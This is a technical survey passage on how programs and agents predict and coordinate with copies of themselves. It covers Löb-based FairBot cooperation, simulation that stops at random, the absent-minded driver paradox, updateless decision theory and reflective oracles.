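Löb's theorem itself has a short proof, which relies on three properties of □. If PA proves a statement, PA can also prove that it does so. If PA proves both an implication and its premise, it proves the conclusion. And PA can verify both of these facts about itself. Now assume that PA proves □p → p. The logical counterpart of quining gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "if PA proves L, then p". The proof then has three steps:

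1. Suppose that PA proves L. Then PA proves "if PA proves L, then p", and it also proves that it proves L. It therefore proves p, so □p holds, and by the assumption p is true.
2. PA can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves "if PA proves L, then p". This is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
3. PA can check the proof of L and so proves that L is provable. Together with the result of step 2, this proves p.

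The argument works even if the two programs have different source code. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. Their source code gives □A → B and □B → A. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each part, so both programs cooperate. Hence PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B), and by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

FairBots written in different programming languages can therefore cooperate. They can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems prove everything provable in some common system strong enough for the argument. Barasz and colleagues extend this to a class of programs whose actions depend only on what PA proves about the opponent's behaviour. Such a program acts the same way against any two opponents that PA proves to behave alike.

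If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 3 when defecting would have earned 5. Barasz and colleagues correct this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. For this second proof, PrudentBot may add the axiom that PA is consistent. It cooperates with its copies and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

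By Löb's theorem, two copies of a program both take whichever action requires a proof that the other copy will take it. If a program defects when it proves that its copy will defect, and otherwise cooperates, the same argument shows that two copies both defect.

*Some constructions for proof based cooperation without loeb* describes two programs that cooperate without relying on Löb's theorem. The first cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies the second's. The second cooperates if it proves that the first cooperates. Since the first program cooperates only after finding a proof, PA can prove that if the first program cooperates, its cooperation is provable, and hence that the second cooperates too. This is the implication the first program needs to prove, so both cooperate. The two programs have different rules, so exact copies would need labels to determine which rule each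 follows.

### When there is no proof to find

Proof search cannot predict every copy. Consider a program that outputs 1 if PA proves that its copy outputs 0, and otherwise outputs 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates only if it proves that its copy defects. This is the contrary program again, with a proof search in place of the predictor. If p is the statement that the program outputs 1, then

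p ↔ □¬p,

because the two runs have the same output.

If the program found a proof of ¬p, it would output 1, and PA could prove this by following the computation to its end. PA would then prove both p and ¬p. So if PA is consistent, there is no proof of ¬p and the program outputs 0. Then ¬p is true, but PA does not prove it.

Provability logic, which studies the properties of □, gives the same answer. By one of its theorems, which Barasz and colleagues use throughout, an equation for p has exactly one solution if p appears on the right-hand side only inside □. Here the solution is □⊥, which means that PA is inconsistent (⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1). Replacing p with □⊥ turns the right-hand side into □¬□⊥, or "PA proves that PA is consistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything,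 including its own consistency, so the two sides are equivalent.

| Rule for two copies | Equation | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 if the copy outputs 1 | p ↔ p | Both true and false work |
| Output 1 if the copy outputs 0 | p ↔ ¬p | None |
| Output 1 if PA proves the copy outputs 1 | p ↔ □p | p is true |
| Output 1 if PA proves the copy outputs 0 | p ↔ □¬p | p is equivalent to □⊥, so it is false if PA is consistent |

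The contradiction in the second row requires a predictor that always answers. The program in the last row avoids it because PA cannot prove what the program will output. Anyone who accepts that PA is consistent can work out that the program outputs 0, and PA with its consistency added as an axiom can prove this. But if the program searched for proofs in that stronger system instead, that system could not prove the program's output either.

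Proof search thus gives marginal accuracy and joint coherence when it finds a proof, and makes no prediction otherwise. It can satisfy the identity constraint in either case. Two exact copies run the same computation, so PA proves that their outputs are equal even when it cannot prove what those outputs are.

Two different programs can fail to coordinate even when they share a goal. In the matching game, suppose one program outputs 1 if it proves that the other outputs 1, and otherwise outputs 0. The other outputs 0 if it proves that the first outputs 0, and otherwise outputs 1. The first program can find its proof only if PA proves that the second program's search fails. But PA cannot prove that a search for a PA proof fails, because it would then prove its own consistency. The second program has the same difficulty. So the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, whereas two copies of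 either program would have matched. Barasz and colleagues left such games, which have more than one good equilibrium, as an open problem.

### Proofs of limited length

Nobody could run FairBot as I have described it. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* notes that no Turing machine can decide whether an arbitrary statement is provable. FairBot has to defect when there is no proof, but an unlimited search that has found nothing so far might still find a proof later. Some readers doubted whether all of the 2014 results would carry over to finite computations, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted the workshop where those results originated.

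A program that is practical to run has to limit the length of the proofs it considers. Löb's argument then needs more care because it uses proofs about the existence of other proofs, and these may exceed the limit. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for the limit, and published it in revised form in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019).

Critch's theorem concerns a family of statements p(k), one for each number k. Suppose that the formal system proves, for all sufficiently large k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of length at most f(k). If f grows fast enough, the system also proves p(k) itself for all sufficiently large k.

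How fast f must grow depends on how long it takes to verify a proof within the system. Let E(n) be a length sufficient to prove that a given proof of length n exists. Then f(k) must eventually exceed E(c log k) for every constant c. The logarithm appears because a proof about p(k) has to contain the number k, which takes about log k digits to write.

For a FairBot that searches all proofs up to length k, p(k) is the statement that it cooperates with its copy, and f(k) is k. If verification squares the length of a proof, E(c log k) is c²(log k)², which k eventually exceeds. If verification lengthened proofs exponentially, with E(n) = 2ⁿ, E(c log₂ k) would be kᶜ, and the condition would fail. So two limited FairBots cooperate if k is large enough and the formal system can verify its own proofs efficiently enough. The theorem guarantees that such a k exists but does not specify its size.

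Critch's cooperation theorem also covers programs with different source code. It applies to agents he calls *G-fair*, which cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that the opponent cooperates. The limit on proof length increases with the length of the opponent's source code, because proofs about longer programs generally have to be longer.

Limiting the contrary program's search lets PA prove that the program outputs 0, by writing out the whole failed search. This proof has to be longer than the limit, since otherwise the program would have found it and output 1. An outside predictor with more time can therefore find the proof, as in Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven.

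### Simulation that stops at random

Proof search is hard to apply to programs that are difficult to interpret. For example, Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. But anyone with the code can still run the network.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) introduced a program that can simulate its opponent without an endless regress. The program, *ε-grounded FairBot*, cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against ε-grounded FairBot and copies the opponent's action.

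When two copies meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each run has a probability ε of stopping the chain, so the probability that it continues past n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This approaches 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The number of runs in it, including the real one, has a geometric distribution with mean

1 × ε + 2 × (1 − ε)ε + 3 × (1 − ε)²ε + … = 1/ε.

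With ε = 0.01, the average chain has 100 runs, and fewer than 1% of chains have more than 500. The innermost run cooperates, and each run above it copies that action, up to the real run. The other real run has a separate chain, perhaps of a different length, which also ends in cooperation. Both copies therefore cooperate with probability 1.

The program works like tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last action. Here the "last action" is the simulated one. To see whether a player could gain by switching programs, suppose that one player's program defects with probability d, both when the opponent simulates it and in the real game. The ε-grounded FairBot then defects with probability (1 − ε)d. With the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the player expects

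3 − (1 − 3ε)d − (1 − ε)d².

If ε is at most 1/3, this is never more than 3, so two copies form a program equilibrium. If ε is larger, a program can get more than 3 by defecting occasionally.

The ε-grounded FairBot's behavior depends on its opponent's output, not its text. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that it even cooperates with the proof-based FairBot. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded program is certain to cooperate, the proof-based program cooperates, and the ε-grounded program then cooperates whether it simulates or not. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that the ε-grounded program is certain to cooperate. Like the original FairBot, the ε-grounded program cooperates with unconditional cooperators. AXRP's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) covers ways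 to avoid this.

Simulation also gives a sensible answer for the contrary program. Suppose that a program outputs 1 with probability ε, and otherwise simulates its copy and outputs the opposite. Its probability p of outputting 1 satisfies

p = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − p), so p = 1/(2 − ε).

For ε = 0.01, p is about 0.5025, close to the contrary program's fixed point of 1/2 when predictions are probabilities. The program does not have to calculate p, because its simulation outputs 1 with the same probability as the real copy. The method therefore has marginal accuracy, meaning that it samples from the correct distribution.

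However, a sample does not show how the two real outputs are related. Suppose the two real runs of this program share all their random bits, but the simulated runs use fresh ones. The real outputs always match, but each run simulates its copy 99% of the time, and whenever it does, its output differs from the copy's. An agent that used these simulations as its joint model would expect a mismatch that cannot happen, and would violate the identity constraint.

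Giving the simulated run the same random bits does not solve the problem, because that run would also decide to simulate, as would the run inside it, and the simulations would never end. For programs whose outputs are certain, as when two ε-grounded FairBots meet, the sampled output matches the real one and all three conditions hold.

### What shared random bits add

Cooper and colleagues found a way for programs that share random numbers to simulate each other without an endless regress. All the programs receive the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If this count, T, is 0, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, giving them the same sequence with one or more numbers removed from the start. The simulated programs then have smaller counts, so the nesting is at most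 T levels deep.

Suppose that ε = 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The real programs have a count of 2. They first simulate every program on the sequence starting at 0.04, where all the programs act immediately. They then simulate every program on the sequence starting at 0.35, where the programs observe the previous round before acting. The real programs act last, after observing both rounds. Each program responds to this history according to a fixed policy, as in a repeated game.

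All the real programs have the same count and see the same history, so they can coordinate. Two exact copies that use only the shared numbers give the same output, as the identity constraint requires. The programs also have private random numbers. If a simulated program uses these, the others see a special symbol instead of its action, and their policies can punish it. The symbol prevents the programs from mistaking the result of a simulated private coin toss for that of the real one.

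The method also works for more than two players, unlike Oesterheld's original program. If each run independently had a probability 1 − ε of simulating two opponents, the number of simulations would tend to grow. For ε below 1/2, the process would end with probability ε/(1 − ε), which is about 1% when ε = 0.01. With a shared sequence, the programs halt with probability 1. For small ε, the expected running time is infinite if every program repeats every simulation, but finite if they store and reuse the results.

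Cooper and colleagues show that players with shared randomness can obtain any combination of payoffs that some joint distribution over actions produces, as long as each player receives more than the minimax payoff. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1. Each member of the half-and-half family gives both players 2.5 − t, which is between 2 and 2.5, so a program equilibrium can provide it. None of these distributions is a correlated equilibrium of the original game, but in the program game, each program can detect the other's defection by simulating it, and punish it.

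Private random numbers are not always enough, even though the programs can still simulate one another. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If anyone defects, up to two defectors get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. But if anyone defects and two pirates have hired lawyers, all three get 9 each.

Suppose all three programs normally cooperate, and the first pirate switches to a program that defects with probability 3/4. This program bases its decision on a random number that stays the same in all the simulations that any one of the other programs runs. Each of the other programs then detects defection in its simulations with probability at most 3/4, independently of whether the first pirate really defects and of what the other program detects, so they sometimes fail to punish a real defection. Whether they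 punish by defecting or by hiring lawyers, the first pirate expects at least 10.65 gold pieces, so cooperation is not an equilibrium.

The simulations give the correct probability of defection, but the punishments do not coincide with the defections they are meant to deter. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that interact only by simulation, and do not punish one another by refusing to halt, cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness. Private randomness suffices in some games, such as those where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions.

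### Watching a simulation together

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) moves the simulation out of the programs and into a device that both agents watch. With a high probability s, the device simulates the agents' whole interaction and shows them the result before they act. Otherwise, they must act immediately. The same rule applies to the simulated agents, so they usually watch a simulation of their own. Only the real agents' actions determine the payoffs.

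The simulated agents must be able to watch simulations too. Otherwise, an agent that saw a simulation would know that it was not itself simulated and that its choice could not influence the other agent. It would then defect in the prisoner's dilemma, as in the ordinary game.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that their game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated one. The innermost simulation, which finishes first, corresponds to the first round, and the real interaction corresponds to the last. If the rounds are numbered from 0, round k is the real one with probability sᵏ(1 − s), which is also its weight in a repeated game where each round's payoff counts s times as much as the previous round's. Any pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games.

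When two agents use the grim-trigger strategy in the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent that has seen only cooperation so far has probability 1 − s of being in the real interaction, where defecting yields 5 instead of 3. With probability s, it is in a simulation, and its defection causes both real agents to defect and receive 1. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if s ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as for patience in the repeated game. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, as are unfair arrangements in which one agent extorts the other.

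Both agents see the same pairs of past actions, so their records agree even if their programs differ. But the records cover only earlier rounds. An agent whose strategy is to defect after a certain number of rounds may cooperate in every simulation it shows and then defect in the real interaction. To predict the current action, each agent must therefore know the other's strategy as well as the history. Two exact copies with deterministic strategies see the same history and act alike, which satisfies the identity constraint. If the agents use private random bits, their current actions are independent given the history, and a joint model has to include this independence.

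As Kovarik and colleagues stress, a simulated agent's action affects what the real agents see, so the reasoning is compatible with causal decision theory. The incentive to cooperate does not require the agents to be copies or to treat their own choices as evidence about each other's. But the agent must be uncertain about whether it is real. When it chooses, it knows how many simulations ran below it but not how many are above it. It assigns probability sⁿ(1 − s) to being n levels away from reality, so with s = 0.99 it gives itself only a 1% chance of being real.

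## One policy run more than once, 1997 to 2016

An agent can be unsure which run it is even when nothing is simulated. Economists had studied this uncertainty in the problem of a forgetful driver who makes the same decision twice and cannot tell which time is which. He cannot read his own source code or run a copy of himself, but each time he decides, he has to take the other decision into account.

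### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a man who sits in a bar planning his drive home. The second exit from the highway leads home and is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The intersections look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all of this when he makes his plan.

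Piccione and Rubinstein call a decision-maker *absent-minded* if he cannot distinguish two points on the same path. His plan must then prescribe the same thing at both points, so it works like a program run at each intersection on the same input. They also mention John Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the decision-maker is an organization whose agents share the same interests and act at different times under common instructions, so the agents are copies of each other. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that the driver is unusual among such problems in that his two decisions correlate only because of his poor memory.

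To get home, the driver must continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, so the two runs must give different outputs. A fixed rule cannot achieve this. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. Tossing a coin in the bar to choose between these two rules doesn't help either, because both runs then follow the same toss. But he can toss a new coin at each intersection. He then gets home with probability 1/4 and reaches the motel with probability 1/4, for an average of 1.25. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, the plan is worth

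4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Isbell had shown that a decision-maker who is not absent-minded always has a deterministic plan at least as good as any plan that randomizes along the way.

### Second thoughts on the road

Suppose the driver follows the best plan, p = 2/3, and comes to an intersection. Over many trips, he would reach the first intersection every time and the second two-thirds of the time. Three of every five arrivals would therefore be at the first intersection, so he gives probability 3/5 to being there.

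He now reconsides p, and supposes that any change will apply at both intersections. If he is at the first, a new p is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p) = 8/5 + (6/5)p − (9/5)p²,

which is greatest at p = 1/3. So he wants to abandon his plan and exit more often. But a plan with p = 1/3 is worth only 1 in the bar, less than the 4/3 he started with. His preferences have not changed and he has learned nothing, since he knew all along that he would come to an intersection.

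The conflict also arises if the driver cannot randomize. His best plan is then to continue, so when he reaches an intersection, he assigns probability 1/2 to being at each. Exiting has an expected payoff of 2, against 1 for continuing, so he prefers to exit. But if he always exits, he must still be at the first intersection, where he should continue. As with the contrary program, no definite prediction of his choice stays correct once he knows it.

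The calculation that led to p = 1/3 mixes two plans, because it applies the new p to both runs but takes the probability of 3/5 from the old p. Piccione and Rubinstein looked for a p that is best given the beliefs it would produce, and found only p = 4/9. The driver then gives probability 9/13 to being at the first intersection and doesn't want to change p. But when he evaluates this plan at the bar, its expected payoff is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than he would expect from tossing a fair coin at each intersection.

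### Holding the other run fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry replied the same year in *The Absent-Minded Driver*. They agreed that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but denied that he faces a paradox. A driver at an intersection controls only what he does there. Another run decides at the other intersection, so he should hold that run's behaviour fixed while he compares his own options.

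Let q be the probability that the other run continues, and p the probability that this one does. The driver is at the first intersection with probability 1/(1 + q) and at the second with probability q/(1 + q). At the first, he gets past with probability p, and the other run then earns him 4(1 − q) + q, so his expected payoff is p(4 − 3q). At the second it is 4 − 3p. Altogether he expects

[p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)] / (1 + q) = [4q + (4 − 6q)p] / (1 + q).

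If q is less than 2/3, the coefficient of p is positive and he should continue for certain. If q is more than 2/3, he should exit for certain. In both cases p differs from q, so the answer can't be right for both runs. At q = 2/3 the coefficient is zero, so every p is equally good, including 2/3. Requiring p = q therefore gives the same plan he made in the bar.

Piccione and Rubinstein also gave this solution in their original paper, and credited conversations with Aumann and Roger Myerson for help with it. They checked it by comparing the two actions at the planned p. Exiting yields 4 if he is at the second intersection, which has probability 2/5, so its average is 8/5. Continuing yields an average of 2 from the first intersection and 1 from the second, so its overall average is also 8/5.

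The driver thus expects 8/5 on the road, although he expected 4/3 in the bar, because trips that reach the second intersection are worth more on average and include two decisions each. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) shows that such shifts can occur even for someone with no choice to make. Suppose a car exits with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections, and a passenger cannot tell the intersections apart. Before the trip, the passenger gives probability 1/4 to the car passing both. At an intersection, the passenger thinks it is the first with probability 2/3, so the probability of passing both becomes 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/3.

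One run predicts that the other will take an action with probability q, and the program actually takes it with probability p. Both runs use the same program, so the prediction is accurate only if p = q, which is the marginal accuracy condition for this problem. Each run draws its own random bits, so the draws are independent and p alone determines the joint model.

Without the condition p = q, there is also a solution in which one run always continues and the other always exits, since each is doing the best it can given the other. Two agents with different labels could play this way even if the labels had nothing to do with who reaches which intersection. They would earn 4 when the one who continues comes first and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. Copies with no labels can't use this better arrangement, because p = q rules it out. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein,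 1997), which classifies the replies to their earlier paper, identifies Itzhak Gilboa as the economist who treats the driver as two agents.

### Is the other run really fixed?

Piccione and Rubinstein were not convinced that the driver should hold the other run fixed. If he does so when considering p = 1, he assumes that the other run will stick to 2/3 whatever he decides, even though the same man reasons the same way in both runs. He could instead assume that he will adopt the same rule at every intersection, which leads to p = 4/9. They found some intuitive appeal in both assumptions but thought neither universally valid.

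A causal decision theorist can answer that the driver's present choice has no effect on a choice he made earlier. If he is at the first intersection, it affects only whether he will face another choice, not how he will make it. On this view, he compares actions with q fixed, and p = q tests whether his reasoning has reached a stable answer. An evidential decision theorist will object that the driver's choice is evidence about the other run, so he should never consider a p that differs from q.

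The evidential approach can also recover the original plan, but it needs a different rule for beliefs. Suppose the driver lets his belief about where he is vary with p and still uses long-run frequencies. His expected payoff is then 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p), which is greatest at about p = 0.53. This is wrong because it counts trips with two decisions twice. If he instead gives each trip its ordinary probability and divides it among the decisions on that trip, his expected payoff is 4p − 3p² again, and he chooses p = 2/3.

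Piccione and Rubinstein found a way to exploit this second rule for beliefs. Chance sends a decision-maker down one of two roads with equal probability. One road has a single decision point and the other has two, and all three look the same. Under the rule, he gives probability 1/2 to being on the road with one decision point, so he accepts a bet that pays him $1.10 if he is there and costs him $1 if he is not. If someone offers the bet at every decision point, he wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 half the time, an average loss of 45 cents. An evidential reasoner would refuse the bet, because accepting once on the longer road means accepting twice. The example is therefore a serious problem for the rule only when it is combined with causal reasoning. If the driver holds the other run fixed, the rule also fails to support p = 2/3, because he would strictly prefer to continue.

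The driver also has no incentive on the road to choose 2/3, because once he expects the other run to use 2/3, every probability is equally good. In the bar, 2/3 is strictly the best. Foster and Young's players had the same problem in Matching Pennies. The driver is in a better position because he and the other run share the plan and have the same aims, so he can simply carry it out.

Piccione and Rubinstein also questioned whether standard decision theory applies to the driver's problem. In the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, the possible states of the world do not depend on what the agent does, but whether the driver is at the second intersection depends on what he did at the first. They thought it obvious that a driver who can commit himself should follow the best plan, but took no firm view on how to resolve the paradox.

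### Two copies with different labels

A post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver* introduced the example to readers of LessWrong, an online forum where people were developing decision theories for artificial agents. One such theory was *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai had proposed there in 2009. An updateless agent evaluates its options from the point of view it had before it observed anything, much as the driver does in the bar.

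McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, formally states two versions of the theory. In the earlier one, UDT1, the agent has a list of programs that make up the world and assigns a utility to each combination of their possible histories. It also has a function M, which Dai called a *mathematical intuition*. Given an input X and a possible output Y, M gives the probability of each combination of histories if the agent's program were to output Y on X. The agent calculates the expected utility of each Y and outputs the one with the highest.

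UDT1 solves the absent-minded driver problem if its outputs can be probabilities. Both intersections supply the same input, so an output for that input applies to both runs, and the best output is a 2/3 probability of continuing. UDT1 can also coordinate two copies that receive the same input. Suppose both get $100 if they both press button 1, $200 if they both press button 2, and nothing otherwise. The agent can use M to infer that if it presses button 2, the copy will too, so it chooses button 2.

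Copies with different inputs are harder to handle. In *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, published in 2010, Dai considered the differing game with labels, in which two copies, labelled 1 and 2, win only if they choose differently. To apply UDT1, copy 1 must predict what copy 2 would do if copy 1 output 0. Suppose M assigns probability r to copy 2 outputting 1 in that case. Nothing in the game distinguishes the two outputs, so if M treats them alike, it also assigns probability r to copy 2 outputting 0 if copy 1 output 1. Both options then have an expected payoff of r, and copy 1 has to break the tie.

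If the program breaks ties by taking the smaller number, copy 1 outputs 0. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also outputs 0, so they lose. When r is 1, the agent expects to win, but its tie-breaking rule makes the prediction false. When r is 0, it correctly expects to lose whatever it does. So the only consistent prediction here is that both copies lose.

Some readers defended UDT1 by arguing that a suitable M would succeed. For example, M could predict that copy 1 outputs 0 and copy 2 outputs 1, each regardless of what the other does. Each copy would then respond correctly, and both predictions would come true. The formalism allows this because it does not specify where M comes from. But the reverse prediction would work just as well, and if the copies relied on opposite predictions, they would both output the same number. Whoever supplies M must therefore give both copies the same prediction,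 which already solves the coordination problem for them.

Dai's new version, UDT1.1, solved this by having the agent choose a whole table that maps inputs to outputs. The agent sets its input aside and calculates the expected utility of every table f it could follow. M now gives the probability of each combination of histories if the program were to implement f. The agent selects the best table, f*, and only then looks up the output for its actual input.

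| Table | Output for label 1 | Output for label 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This does not remove ties, since tables 01 and 10 are equally good. McAllister's definition refers to the table that maximizes expected utility, as if only one did. If copy 1 selects 01 and copy 2 selects 10, both output 0 and lose. If each selects a table with its own coin toss, they choose the same one only half the time, which is no better than tossing coins for the outputs. The copies must break the tie the same way, for example by taking the first table in numerical order.

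The copies can rely on this because neither has used its label yet. Both runs select f* by the same calculation, so the identity constraint applies to the selection even though the runs have different inputs. If the calculation is deterministic or uses the same random bits, both runs select the same table. Each copy can then predict exactly what the other will do, and the selected table is the joint model. UDT1 lacks this guarantee because its runs diverge before either has decided anything.

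The guarantee depends on the copies being alike in everything except their inputs. They need the same M, the same list of tables, the same ranking of those tables and the same order for ties. Dai pointed out that the problem is harder for otherwise identical agents with different preferences, because each might consider a different table best. The list of tables can also be impractically long. With two outputs and n possible inputs there are 2ⁿ tables, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 inputs.

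### When every run acts for the best

Checking one run's choice at a time would be much easier than comparing whole tables. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a co-author of *Reflective Oracles*, proved a theorem about how the two methods are related. It covers what Taylor calls *memoryless Cartesian environments*. The world starts in a known state. In each state the agent receives an observation and acts, and the world moves to another state until it reaches one that ends the process. The theorem relies on these assumptions:

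- The agent remembers nothing, so its policy sets the probability of each action from the current observation alone, with a fresh random draw each time.
- The agent knows the probabilities with which the world moves from state to state.
- The utility depends only on the final state and is the same for every run.
- The expected number of steps is finite, whatever the policy and the starting state.
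- The agent influences the world only through its actions, and the description of the world settles in advance where runs of the agent occur.

For a given policy, let F(s) be the expected number of visits to state s. An agent that receives an observation assigns each state consistent with that observation a probability proportional to F(s). This rule gave the driver his 3/5. Let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of taking action a in state s if every later run follows the policy. A policy is *locally optimal* if every action it ever takes has the highest expected Q, given the observation. Each run then acts as CDT recommends, with the other runs held fixed.

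Taylor proved that every policy with the highest possible expected utility is locally optimal. To see why, take a policy that is not. After some observation, it sometimes takes an action b although another action, a, has a higher expected Q. Shift a small probability ε from b to a. Each visit to a state s with that observation changes the expected utility by about ε times Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), and the expected number of visits is F(s). The total change is therefore about

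ε × the sum of F(s)[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] over those states.

This sum is positive, because the agent's beliefs are proportional to F(s). The policy can therefore be improved, and was not the best.

For the driver, continuing instead of exiting gains 4 − 3p at the first intersection, which he visits once. At the second, which he reaches with probability p, continuing loses 3. Weighted by expected visits, the total is 4 − 3p − 3p, or 4 − 6p, which is the slope of the plan's expected payoff, 4p − 3p². Aumann and colleagues' calculation gives the same answer as the plan made in the bar because both solve for the p at which this slope is zero.

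Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved the corresponding result for finite decision problems. Taylor's version also covers problems with no upper limit on the number of runs, and it applies to Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs a copy of the chooser. A chooser who cannot tell the two runs apart assigns probability 1/2 to being the copy. If the chooser is the copy, declining the thousand causes the predictor to supply the million. If not, taking the thousand gains a thousand. Declining is therefore better by $499,500 on average, even for a causal decision theorist. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study how this approach generalizes.

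This argument holds only if the copy cares about the real chooser's money, as the assumption of a single utility requires. Twins in the prisoner's dilemma who each want only their own payoff violate that assumption, so the theorem does not imply that they should cooperate.

The converse of Taylor's theorem is false, because a policy can be locally optimal without being the best one. If the driver instead gets 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving on, the best policy is to continue every time, which earns 2. But a driver who always exits is certain to be at the first intersection. If he continued there, the next run of the policy would exit and he would get 0 instead of 1, so always exiting is locally optimal. A policy of continuing with probability p is worth 1 − p + 2p². The slope of this value is zero at p = 1/4, so that policy is locally optimal too, although it is worth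 7/8, the lowest value of any policy.

Copies with labels can get stuck in the same way. In the differing game, tossing separate fair coins is locally optimal but wins only half the time. To win every time, the copies must change their responses to both labels at once. A run that holds the others fixed never evaluates such a change, whereas UDT1.1 compares it with the alternatives.

Taylor did not see how to extend the theorem to environments that break its last assumption, such as one where the agent simulates its predictor. If the predictor also simulates the agent, the regress returns, and no description of the world can list in advance where all the runs are.

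## Reflective oracles: accurate answers about programs that query the same oracle, 2014 to 2016

Taylor had already worked with Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano on programs that try to predict each other. Their solution was to have the programs query a shared oracle instead of simulating each other. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such an oracle can answer accurately even about programs that query it.

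"Reflective Oracles: A Foundation for Classical Game Theory" aims for a theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world, like rocks or clouds. Classical game theory needs a list of the players to describe a game. An agent with a reflective oracle needs only a program that describes its surroundings, and that program may contain copies of the agent.

The idea went through several versions. In *Forum Digest*, Jessica Taylor (jessicata, 2015) recounts that Fallenstein started with statements in formal logic and that Christiano suggested using programs instead. An early version always answered 0 about programs that might run forever. Later versions leave such answers partly open, which makes the oracle easier to use.

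### What the oracle must get right

The programs in this theory can toss a coin with any rational bias, and they can call the oracle O. A program calls O with a program M and a rational threshold r between 0 and 1 to query whether the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than r. O returns 1 for yes or 0 for no, possibly at random. Since M may also call O, P(M = 1) can depend on O's answers.

Take first the programs that halt with probability 1 and output 0 or 1. The oracle is *reflective* if it meets two conditions for every such program M and every threshold r:

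- If P(M = 1) > r, then O(M, r) = 1 with certainty.
- If P(M = 1) < r, then O(M, r) = 0 with certainty.

If P(M = 1) equals r, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 1 with any probability.

One answer reveals only which side of the threshold the probability lies on, but a program can find the value by binary search. It queries the oracle with r = 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval. Ten answers narrow the interval to less than 0.001, and *reflective oracles and superationality* points out that the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the precision. If a threshold equals P(M = 1), the random answer may send the search into either half, but all later answers lead back towards that threshold. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which still uses the construction, notes that the search converges to the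 correct value in either case. An agent can therefore learn its copy's marginal to any precision without simulating the copy.

For programs that may run forever, the second condition becomes that O(M, r) = 0 with certainty if P(M = 0) > 1 − r. This is equivalent to the original condition for programs that always halt. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.5 and 0 for thresholds above 0.7, but the conditions don't determine its answers for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.7. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition, as does Kusum's *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026). It requires the oracle to answer 1 for thresholds below a single number q and 0 for thresholds above it. In this example, q is somewhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and the oracle in effect treats M as a program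 that always halts and outputs 1 with probability q.

The oracle is therefore guaranteed to be accurate only about programs that halt. Two copies that only simulate each other still run forever, so the oracle may give any answer about them.

### The liar program

Fallenstein and colleagues test the definition on the program

M = 1 − O(M, 0.5),

which asks whether it outputs 1 more than half the time and then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that P(M = 1) = 1 − a. If a were less than 1/2, M would output 1 more than half the time, and the first condition would require a = 1. If a were more than 1/2, the second condition would require a = 0. Only a = 1/2 remains. P(M = 1) is then exactly at the threshold, where the oracle may randomize.

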